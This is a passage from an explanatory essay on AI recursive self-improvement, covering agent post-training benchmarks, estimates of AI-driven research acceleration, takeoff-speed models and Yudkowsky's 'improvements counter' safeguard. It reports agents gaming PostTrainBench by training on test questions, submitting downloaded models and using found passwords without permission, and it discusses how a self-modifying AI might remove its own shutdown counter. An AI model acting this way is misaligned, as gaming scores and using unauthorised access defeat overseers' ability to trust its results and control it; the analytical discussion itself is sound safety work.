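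Part of the improvement over the base models can be achieved without training. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the base models' prompts, the average rose from 7.5% to 18.1%. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's lead over that figure came from function calling, where the models it trained averaged 75.9%, compared with 1.7% for the prompted base models. On mathematics, programming and health advice, its models did no better than the prompted base models, and on science and writing they did only slightly better.

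However, agents sometimes beat the professionals on narrow targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma to score 89% on function calling, while Google's version scored 67%. Another agent beat the official version of the small model SmolLM3 by 91% to 84%. The official versions took thousands of GPU-hours to train, while the agents used ten. But the companies' developers wanted models that could do many things well, and the agents only had to raise one score.

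Newer agents have closed much of the remaining gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026) gives results for one of the four base models, Qwen3-4B, with two stronger models as agents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8:

| Benchmark | Base model | Official version | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function calling | 0.0% | 84.0% | 93.5% | 47.0% |
| School mathematics | 21.1% | 82.2% | 75.0% | 51.5% |
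| Competition mathematics | not given | 26.7% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Programming | 6.1% | 70.1% | 56.1% | 29.0% |
| Science | 4.9% | 33.3% | 30.5% | 27.7% |
| Health advice | 0.0% | 29.6% | 27.5% | 32.6% |
| Creative writing | 0.4% | 49.2% | 13.6% | 37.2% |
| Weighted average | 4.5% | 44.8% | 36.5% | 30.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the official version. In the March study, Opus 4.6 closed 36%, although that figure covers all four base models. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the official version on function calling but far worse on creative writing, and Opus 4.8 did better than the official version only on health advice. Each figure in the agents' columns comes from a separate model trained for that benchmark, while all the official figures come from a single model.

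In July 2026 OpenAI claimed a practical success of the same kind, announcing that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the models' safety and abilities doesn't mention this.

Some agents cheated on PostTrainBench. They trained models on the test questions, submitted a finished model they had downloaded, or found passwords for paid AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. A language model checked each run for forbidden training data and substituted models, and runs it caught got the base model's score. Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine also cheated, but here the effects could spread further, because an agent that trained its own successor on the test answers would produce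 a model that looked better than it was, and might then give that model the next round of work.

Several groups have raised scores on PostTrainBench with scaffolds that organise the search for data or divide the work into fixed stages. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) takes an approach nearer to recursive self-improvement. It generates many post-training tasks for agents to practise on and records what the agents do. Developers can then train a model on these records to build skill at training models into its weights.

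### The speed of training code

Whenever Anthropic releases a Claude model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

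Anthropic built and ran the test, reported the results itself, and sells the model that did so well. It warns against reading the 52 as a speed-up of real training, because the figure depends on how inefficient the original code was. For comparison, AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training code cut total training time by only 1%.

The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. A 3-fold speed-up is between one and two doublings, and a 52-fold speed-up is almost six. The comparison with people is less exact, because Anthropic says how long a person would need to reach a 4-fold speed-up, but not how far the person would get in a week or how long Claude took. This matters because PaperBench suggests that an agent's early lead may not last. Even so, a person would need almost four more doublings from there to catch up, and each is likely to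 be harder than the one before.

Some support comes from outside Anthropic. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents conduct a large automated search for better ways to train NanoGPT, a small language model that many people have competed to train quickly. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the experiments with a fixed measure of success, and note that by the company's account its agents exceeded the human baseline. As with Anthropic's test, the goal was easy to measure, each trial took few resources, and the agents could run many trials.

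Anthropic also reports success on the AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The result can fall anywhere between the weak model's performance and what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of this gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring method. The solution did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies sell.

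### Research without a score

In all these tests, someone had decided in advance what would count as an improvement and how to measure it. Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents perform when nobody has done this. They took the main question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. An agent worked on each question and wrote its own paper. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same question, then reviewed it.

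One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables of data receives data unlike its usual input. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, a separate GPU budget, and web access.

The agents did almost all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and kept the GPUs working. When four rented machines crashed repeatedly because of a missing directory, an agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers had to repair only one technical fault, a bug in the scaffold. They also gave the agents an extra day and asked them to rewrite their papers more clearly.

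The reviewers still gave both papers clear rejections, scoring one 2 and the other 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The agents went wrong when those ideas didn't work. The agent studying tables considered six approaches and gave up on each of them within fourteen hours, after small tests on artificial examples. Although it had about 110 hours left, it stopped looking for a better approach and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

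The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later raised. The agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding qualifications, and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a reliable AI reviewer could help train better research agents, because recognising a bad paper seems easier for these models than writing a good one. But the reviewers in this experiment saw only bad papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done equally well.

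The researchers repeated the work on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold to check whether the original scaffold had caused the problems. The new agent found a real dataset to test its ideas on, which was an improvement. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, and had little left to test the best one properly or write it up. Its paper had many of the same faults.

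Before the main experiment, after some trial runs had failed, Kirgis and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5, a stronger model from Anthropic, to improve the scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on a single example and did not fix the main problems. In this small test of an AI improving an AI researcher, Fable 5 made the same kind of mistake as the researcher. It might have done better if Anthropic had not deliberately limited its abilities in advanced AI research.

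Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the researchers who ran the study say they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Bias is more likely to have affected the marks for originality than the findings of more basic faults, such as drawing a general conclusion from a few failed attempts. The researchers behind the original papers also had months and far more computing power, but the Claude agents left so much of their budget unused that a larger one would probably not have changed the outcome.

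Kirgis's study is consistent with Anthropic's results. In the experiment with weak and strong models, the agents could see after each trial how much of the gap they had closed. An agent can use such a score, instead of its own judgement, to determine whether an idea is promising. The agents in Kirgis's study had to judge this themselves, and did so badly.

### Whether these systems are infrahuman improvers

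AI systems are now better than experts at speeding up a well-defined piece of training code. They sometimes beat professional developers at training a small model for one narrow purpose, and on familiar prediction problems they often do as well as the better human competitors. They are still worse than experts at training a model that is good at many things, though the gap is shrinking, and they can do very badly on unfamiliar problems. They are weakest at judging whether an experiment has answered the question and when to abandon an approach.

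This unevenness fits Yudkowsky's scale of code understanding quite well. Agents that speed up training code work at his third level, where an AI tests alternative algorithms against a simple measure. The failures in broad post-training and open-ended research suggest that current systems have not reached the fourth level, which requires understanding intelligence as a whole.

The profile also resembles the infrahuman improver of the early texts. Current systems have its speed and its feel for code, but they are much less persistent than one would expect of a machine. Agents stopped early on MLE-bench in 2024 and on PaperBench in 2025. Testers of GPT-5.5 (2026) had to tell it to continue each time it stopped before the end of its ten hours on PostTrainBench. Yudkowsky also expected an AI to benefit from extra hardware, but when Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o a second GPU, they found no sign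 in the records they read that the model had tried to use it.

He also expected an AI to see its own workings better than people see theirs. None of these tests shows such an advantage. The agents improved other models by training them and measuring the results, as human engineers do.

These systems are infrahuman by the definition used here, because people still supply much of the judgement. Researchers disagree about how much that judgement matters. Anthropic argues that great new ideas are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which it says Claude does well. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much on raising a score on a known measure.

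Models' research judgement may also be improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the work turned out, compared each answer with the researcher's choice. It preferred the model's answer 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model in April 2026. However, these choices had been selected because they were poor, which made them easier to improve on. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' answers only about 20% of the time.

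Taken at face value, the two figures allow a rough estimate of when researchers would gain by letting the model make all such decisions. If researchers choose poorly in a fraction p of cases, the model does better in 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of all cases. That is more than half only if p is above about 0.68, so researchers would have to choose poorly about two times out of three.

Whether a system below human level could sustain its own improvement depends on how often its goal has to change. Current agents might do most of the work of raising a fixed score, but they seem poorly equipped to replace a score that no longer measures progress well. The agents in Kirgis's study kept their approach even after reviewers told them it was failing.

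## How fast self-improvement was expected to go, and whether it now speeds itself up

Even if people must keep choosing the goals, AI can shorten the time between their decisions. The early writers thought this time might shrink to almost nothing, because an AI could change itself at processor speed. As of late 2026, a round of improvement at the leading companies still takes weeks or months, and researchers disagree about how much each round speeds up the next.

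### The early case for speed

Yudkowsky's case began with the ten-million-fold gap in speed between processors and neurons. If an AI's thinking sped up in the same proportion, it could do more than a thousand years of thinking in an hour. The brain makes up for much of this difference by running billions of neurons at once, so a fast clock helps most with work that proceeds one step at a time.

He also assumed, for safety's sake, that the AI might need no human input between changes. Programmers take hours or days to read a result, think of a change and write it. A program that did all this alone would wait only for its processor.

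In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky also argued that delay lowers the threshold, and he expected it to make the rise faster and higher. He reasoned that the less efficient the first AI is, the more computing power its makers need to run it, and the AI can use all of that power once it has improved its own code. The longer the research takes, the more powerful the computers will be. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, as he assumed elsewhere, it grows about a thousandfold in fifteen years.

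This argument works best if hardware is plentiful and only the right software is missing. In deep learning, however, companies have made models more capable largely by using more chips, so the first model able to sustain its own improvement may already need much of its developer's hardware.

Part of the argument still holds, because a company can run many copies of a model once it has trained one. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. More chips would allow more copies, although the copies also need chips for their experiments.

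### Slower forecasts

Goertzel at first expected AI to become more intelligent slowly, within a human economy. In a mailing-list message, *'friendly AI' research*, Yudkowsky (2000) hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that designers should prepare for one. By May 2003 Goertzel was predicting a "semi-hard" takeoff, which he did not find very reassuring.

He said so in an exchange on SL4 with Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who expected a soft takeoff. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, agreed that intelligence would eventually rise very quickly, but only years or even decades after the first intelligent machines. He thought difficult technical problems would remain after the first signs of machine intelligence, and a machine would need a lot of experience to use its intelligence well. People take decades to mature, and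 higher animals generally take longer than lower ones. A superintelligent machine might learn faster than a person but also have more to learn.

Hibbard thought intelligent machines were decades away because of the grounding problem. He argued that a machine can't reason intelligently about horses unless it connects the word with the sight, sound, smell and feel of a horse. Language models have since learned to reason usefully about many subjects mostly from text, so this part of his argument now looks weak. His point about experience has held up better, because however fast an AI thinks, it usually has to train something with a new method to find out whether the method works.

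Hanson, an economist, argued in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky that progress comes mostly from many modest improvements by many people, who copy, buy and build on each other's work. He thought one project relying on its own discoveries was unlikely to overtake the world suddenly, because it would be competing with everyone else's combined effort. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could use its gains to improve its own design, which no company or economy had ever done.

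Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a mathematical model to suggest how a takeoff could happen in the kind of world Hanson described. The model defines a "reproduction number" for AI research that plays nearly the same role as k. This number covers the whole research system, including the people in it, and accounts for improvements at one company helping another. Suppose each improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 further improvements at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Neither company could sustain the growth alone, but together they produce 1.1 further improvements for each one they make, so the growth sustains itself. If secrecy cuts the exchange from 0.4 to 0.2, the total falls to 0.9 and the growth dies away.

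### What happens in one cycle

For today's language models, a full round of improvement goes roughly like this:

1. Researchers, or agents under their direction, decide what to try.
2. They write the code and collect the data.
3. They test the idea by training experimental models.
4. The company puts the ideas that worked into a large training run.
5. Staff evaluate the new model, which then helps with research on the next one.

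AI has sped up the writing of code more than anything else on this list. Suppose that coding takes up half of a project's time and AI makes it ten times as fast. Coding then takes 5% of the original time and everything else still takes 50%, so the whole project goes about 1.8 times as fast. Another tenfold gain in coding would save only 4.5% more of the original time, and even instant coding would only double the project's original speed. So if a loop runs through coding alone, k falls with each round.

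Experiments are a large part of the remainder. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. An AI with ten times as many ideas is still limited by the chips it has for testing them, unless it also gets better at choosing which to test. The companies are buying chips quickly, but they also need power, capital and public consent. According to the same paper, at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of local opposition in the first three months of 2026.

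Better algorithms may also need more computing power before they raise capability. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals the amount of training computing multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, that same amount and the quality of the algorithms. With 10 units of computing, improving the algorithms from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but improving them from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing without more computing. If real progress is anything like this, a program that rewrites itself on the hardware it already has will soon stop becoming more capable.

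The length of the cycle also limits the speed of a takeoff. In Burtsev's model, the gains from feedback can't grow by more than a factor of the reproduction number in each cycle, however quickly the research goes. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of six months, the gains take at least ten months to double. With a cycle of one hour, they could double in less than two hours, so the same reproduction number can produce a soft takeoff or a hard one.

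Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. They came a month or two apart, though each may have done little to help build the next. An agent can edit its scaffold much faster than this, but the gains from scaffolds have so far levelled off. A takeoff within hours would need either scaffold changes that keep producing gains or a much quicker way to change a model's weights. With current methods, a takeoff over months or years is easier to imagine. A takeoff lasting months would fall between the usual definitions of hard and soft takeoff, and Goertzel's term "semi-hard" might suit it.

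### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software. The share had been under 5% before the preview release of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024. Neither figure measures progress in AI, because an agent can write a lot of code for an experiment from which nobody learns anything.

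In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, its R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

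Mint reported that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26% in August. AI operated at AL3 or above in more than 90% of the work, and at AL5 in none of it. Anthropic based these figures on Slack messages and other internal records, and acknowledged using its own models to rate the work.

A rise from 1% to 26% in six months is very fast, but it doesn't mean research became 26 times as productive. A task moves from AL3 to AL4 when people no longer need to direct it closely, which might save them a few minutes or a day. The index measures how much of the cycle AI handles. To find k, Anthropic would also have to know how much the resulting improvements helped with later ones.

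OpenAI made a similar claim that month in *Research acceleration*. It said that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security, a news site, reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed human intervention.

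The median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a chart posted by Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI. Willison guessed that the steepest part of the rise, which began in late July, came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, one better model led researchers to hand over much more of their work within weeks, which is a necessary part of a feedback loop. The chart doesn't show what OpenAI gained from the spending.

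### Whether progress has sped up

If AI is speeding up its own development, models should be improving faster than they used to. Epoch's Capabilities Index combines models' results on many benchmarks into a single score. In September 2026 Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. AI took over a great deal of coding during that year, but the public trend hardly changed.

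A steady trend doesn't rule out feedback. Research may be getting harder at about the same rate as AI makes researchers more productive, in which case progress would have slowed without AI. The companies have also been adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. The index can't separate the effects of harder research, help from AI, and added staff and chips.

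Anthropic tests more directly whether AI has caused a lasting doubling in the pace of progress. In its September 2026 system card, the document on a new model's safety and abilities, the company found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI, but it did find some acceleration. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

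About six weeks later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, put the speed-up closer to two in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They found that since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

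METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. Since 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. This falls short of Anthropic's test, but the same calculation gives 2.4 at the top of the confidence interval. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the report implied that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for "dramatic acceleration".

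Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

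Unreleased models also raise the estimate. Mowshowitz observed that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. This helps explain why an outside index could look steady while METR found an acceleration inside the company.

METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would risk giving other developers a roadmap. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but didn't list which. He summarized METR as concluding that AI could not yet, by itself,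 make the most important contributions to training a model.

Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported much larger gains, saying that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR got this figure from interviews and informal polls, and people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Even if the staff were right, the overall speed-up could be much smaller. If AI made half of the work twelve times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the work as a whole would go 1.8 times as fast.

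### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

AI can double the pace of progress without starting a takeoff. In the simple multiplication model, the pace doubles when k is 0.5, and a speed-up of 1.7 corresponds to a k of about 0.4. However, the formula gives a k below 1 for any finite speed-up, so researchers can't use it to tell whether k has passed 1. To do that, they need to estimate how much one improvement in AI contributes to the next.

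Cunningham and colleagues attempt this by following one extra point on the Capabilities Index around the loop:

1. A model that scores one point higher makes AI research more productive by some percentage.
2. More productive research makes training algorithms more efficient. The researchers assume that, in the long run, 1% more research effort makes the algorithms 1% more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year.
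3. More efficient algorithms produce a better model. A gain of 1% in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score.

If the first step raises productivity by 15%, the loop returns 15 × 0.065 points, or about one. If it returns more than that, AI can keep accelerating without more staff or chips, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration. The result is close to k but not identical, because improvement in the simple model stops at a limit if k is below 1, while in theirs it can continue below the threshold at a falling rate of growth.

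To estimate the actual gain in productivity, the researchers compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. In early 2025 there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, so each point leads to about 0.6 of another. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true result would be lower.

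Cunningham and colleagues describe the whole calculation as very rough, and changing two of its inputs would substantially change the result. A 2026 METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But by one estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite but do not use in the calculation, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research productivity over 16 points | Further points from each point |
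|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.3 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.6 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.2 |

The combination in the last row would be self-sustaining, but it fits badly with the Capabilities Index. The computing power used for training has grown four- to fivefold a year. Under the model's assumptions, that growth plus a tenfold yearly gain in algorithms would raise the index by about 25 points a year, but Epoch reported a rise of 14 to 16. With a threefold gain in algorithms instead, the predicted rise is about 17 points. This favours the lower results, although data on training computing power have been scarce since 2024.

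The 9% estimate is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest points may each raise productivity by more than that. Anthropic's staff reported twice as large a gain from the newest internal model as they had from Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. At 15% a point, productivity doubles in five points, which Anthropic's models would gain in about nine weeks if they improve at twice Epoch's public rate. The two reports were a few months apart, so the gain per point was probably below 15%, but not far below.

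The futurist Ramez Naam got a lower result in September 2026. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, which would put k between 0.1 and 0.2. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, his main reasons were that AI could automate only short stretches of research, that each step forward takes more effort and money than the last, and that progress had not yet accelerated. METR's assessment has since weakened the third reason, at least for Anthropic, but not the other two.

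Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. They accept that progress has accelerated, but argue that companies have paid more for each unit of progress and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to follow the path of mathematics, where AI went very quickly from unreliable arithmetic to solving major problems. He thinks AI can make great progress in both fields by working extremely persistently on solvable problems that people have left unsolved.

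Patel's argument supports a burst of progress more than a lasting takeoff. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the low branches picks quickly at first, then runs out of apples it can reach. It needs a longer reach to continue, and picking the low apples may not provide one. In the seed-AI argument's terms, the number of improvements can rise sharply while k stays below 1.

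A burst could also be confined to certain abilities. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter in the rest of the economy, and only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to sustain itself. This is an economist's version of Yudkowsky's claim that takeoff depends on skill at rewriting code, not on general intelligence. But Cunningham and colleagues also show that the loop can stall when the parts of research that AI can't improve begin to hold back the rest.

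Burtsev's model also gives some support to a low threshold. The reproduction number depends on how much better AI helps research, what fraction of that help survives testing and integration into the next model, and how quickly research gets harder. It doesn't depend on reaching any particular level of intelligence. Suppose AI's potential contribution is 1.5 times what is needed to offset the growing difficulty. If half of it survives, the reproduction number is 0.75. If better testing raises the surviving share to 80%, the number rises to 1.2, even though the AI is no more intelligent.

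Burtsev also warns against judging the loop by the speed of progress. A company with enough people and chips can advance quickly even if its reproduction number is low, while one whose number has just passed 1 may at first seem to be making ordinary progress. So neither Epoch's steady trend nor METR's twofold acceleration can show whether k is above 1. Most attempts to estimate k directly give values below 1, but they depend heavily on self-reported productivity.

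Two of the economists behind the 15% threshold are reluctant to rule out a takeoff. In a July 2026 note for METR, they wrote that shortages of data, chips or experiments might end an acceleration, but that the evidence for any of these limits was not overwhelming. When METR later assessed Anthropic, it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, although Anthropic redacted the analysis.

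Forecasts that AI research will be automated are more confident than these estimates of feedback. In May 2026 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. In September 2026 Clark, the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and others published a paper that discussed automated AI research. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, the paper included tentative extrapolations in which AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

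Taking people out of the cycle would remove one cause of delay, but k could still be below 1 if each improvement made the next one much harder to find. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that feedback could overcome such diminishing returns. In Burtsev's model, k can be above 1 for a while and then fall below it as a method's easy gains run out. Even a temporary takeoff could carry a system well past human level before it stalled.

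## How much warning developers would get

Developers would get the most warning if the multiplication factor, k, rose slowly towards 1, because their research would speed up enormously before takeoff began. In the simple multiplication model, the AI's contributions make progress twice as fast when k is 0.5, five times as fast at 0.8 and a hundred times as fast at 0.99.

This sign could come late, because each speed-up takes many rounds to build. At a k of 0.9, five rounds produce less than half of the eventual total, and a round at the leading companies takes weeks or months. There might also be no sign if a single new model raised k from 0.4 to 1.2, because the company would cross the threshold without passing through the speeds in between.

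### Why the early texts expected little warning

In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that developers could not judge how close they were to a takeoff from their progress on Friendliness. They could add computing power or make the AI better at rewriting code without working on its goals. Faster computers might push the AI past the takeoff threshold overnight, while its goal system was still unfinished.

If a takeoff lasted only hours, developers who noticed it at once might still be unable to respond. A warning is useful only if it gives them enough time to complete the remaining work. If the programmers needed another three months to finish the goal system and the takeoff lasted a week, noticing it on the first day rather than the fifth would make little difference.

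Yudkowsky proposed a "controlled ascent", in which self-improvement would stop at the first sign of a takeoff so that the programmers could catch up. This would turn a few hours' warning into a delay of weeks or months. He thought it could work only up to what he called the Bayesian Boundary, the point where the AI understands its programmers so well that it can predict anything they might tell it, so hearing from them adds almost no information. He also didn't think any sound goal system could justify a permanent delay. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout.

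Yudkowsky wanted very few people to know about a takeoff in progress, because he feared the news might cause a worldwide panic. He wanted any project that found itself in a takeoff to call an adviser whom the Singularity Institute hoped to employ, and the adviser to tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky.

### The improvements counter

Yudkowsky proposed a mechanical safeguard for programs too simple to understand why they should slow down. Ordinary code would count the program's improvements to itself. Each new heuristic, better version of an old heuristic, or successful change to a setting would count as one improvement. He imagined a program, built much like Eurisko, that makes about 1,000 improvements on a normal day.

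In the first version of the safeguard, if the program makes 50,000 improvements within 24 hours, the counter pages the programmers, saves the program and shuts it down. The code checks the total after every improvement, because an hourly check might come too late.

Suppose the daily count of improvements starts at 1,000 and doubles each day. The program makes 32,000 improvements on the sixth day and 64,000 on the seventh, when it passes the limit. If the count instead grows by 10% a week, it passes the limit only after about 41 weeks. By then the program has made more than three million improvements without setting off the alarm, so a daily limit that catches sudden growth is nearly useless against slow growth.

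The second version counts improvements that nobody has validated. The programmers validate them by pressing a button to confirm that they have been watching the program and that it looked all right as of half an hour ago. Yudkowsky suggested several responses as the total rises:

| Improvements without validation | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get a preliminary alert |
| 50,000 | The program stops improving itself and calls the programmers |
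| 51,000 | The program saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate emergency code shuts it down if it has failed to do so itself |

The last response is for an AI that is mature enough to include the earlier responses among its goals but is not yet aware of all of its own code.

At the normal rate, programmers who validate the day's work every evening would never trigger a halt. If they took a two-week holiday, the program would make 14,000 improvements, enough for an alert but not a halt. If it sped up to 10,000 improvements an hour, they could let it continue as long as they validated its work at least every five hours.

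If the daily count starts doubling just as the programmers leave, the total passes 10,000 on the fourth day and 50,000 on the sixth. The programmers have about 53 hours between the alert and the halt. If the program does not stop at the halt, it reaches the shutdown limit 45 minutes later.

A much faster takeoff would leave developers out of the process. Suppose the program starts at one improvement a minute, which is close to the normal rate, and the rate doubles every minute. The alert goes out in the fourteenth minute, and the halt comes a little over two minutes later. By then, the next 1,000 improvements would take less than two seconds. The counter might still work, but only because it halts the program without waiting for anyone to answer the alert.

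Yudkowsky preferred a halt to an immediate shutdown because a halt would let the programmers finish their work with the AI's help. He allowed for another 1,000 improvements after the halt because some learning might continue automatically. The halt would also let programmers make a set of coordinated changes during ordinary development without the AI altering itself in the meantime.

He admitted that the counter had serious flaws. It gives every improvement equal weight, so a change that doubles the program's ability counts the same as a minor adjustment. It also misses an AI that reaches general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. And an AI rewriting its own code might mistake the counter for a bug and remove it.

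A cleverer AI might notice that something had shut it down for eight hours and conclude that this was bad. Yudkowsky therefore thought that a maturing AI needed its own reason to slow down. In his design, the AI values self-improvement because it expects the improvement to make it more reliably Friendly later. If it also believes that changing too far without outside guidance could make it less Friendly, it no longer wants to improve further. In his example, the value of more growth falls from +1,000 to −100 at the first limit and to −10,000 at the second. Past improvements keep their value, so the AI has no reason to undo them. It might also report improvements that the counter had missed.

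Yudkowsky also recognised that an AI that fully understands why it should slow down probably has a good enough goal system to handle a fast takeoff anyway, which limits the value of controlled ascent. It is most useful for an AI that is too immature to be safe at speed but mature enough to accept a reason for waiting. He thought such an AI was possible if it knew it could be wrong and treated its programmers' statements as evidence about what its goals should be. He did not show how wide this range of maturity is, or that an AI would stay in it long enough for the programmers to finish their work.

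He still recommended the counter for every self-improving program, because he thought it offered 90% of the possible protection for 10% of the effort. Most of today's self-modifying agents have a cruder limit. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, stopped after 80 iterations regardless of how much it had improved.

### Tests that run out of range

METR's time horizon is the closest thing to a public improvements counter for language models. It is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the tasks come from three sets: short computer jobs, longer software problems and the research-engineering problems of RE-Bench. METR runs each model several times on each task, fits a curve to its success rate as the tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

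| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
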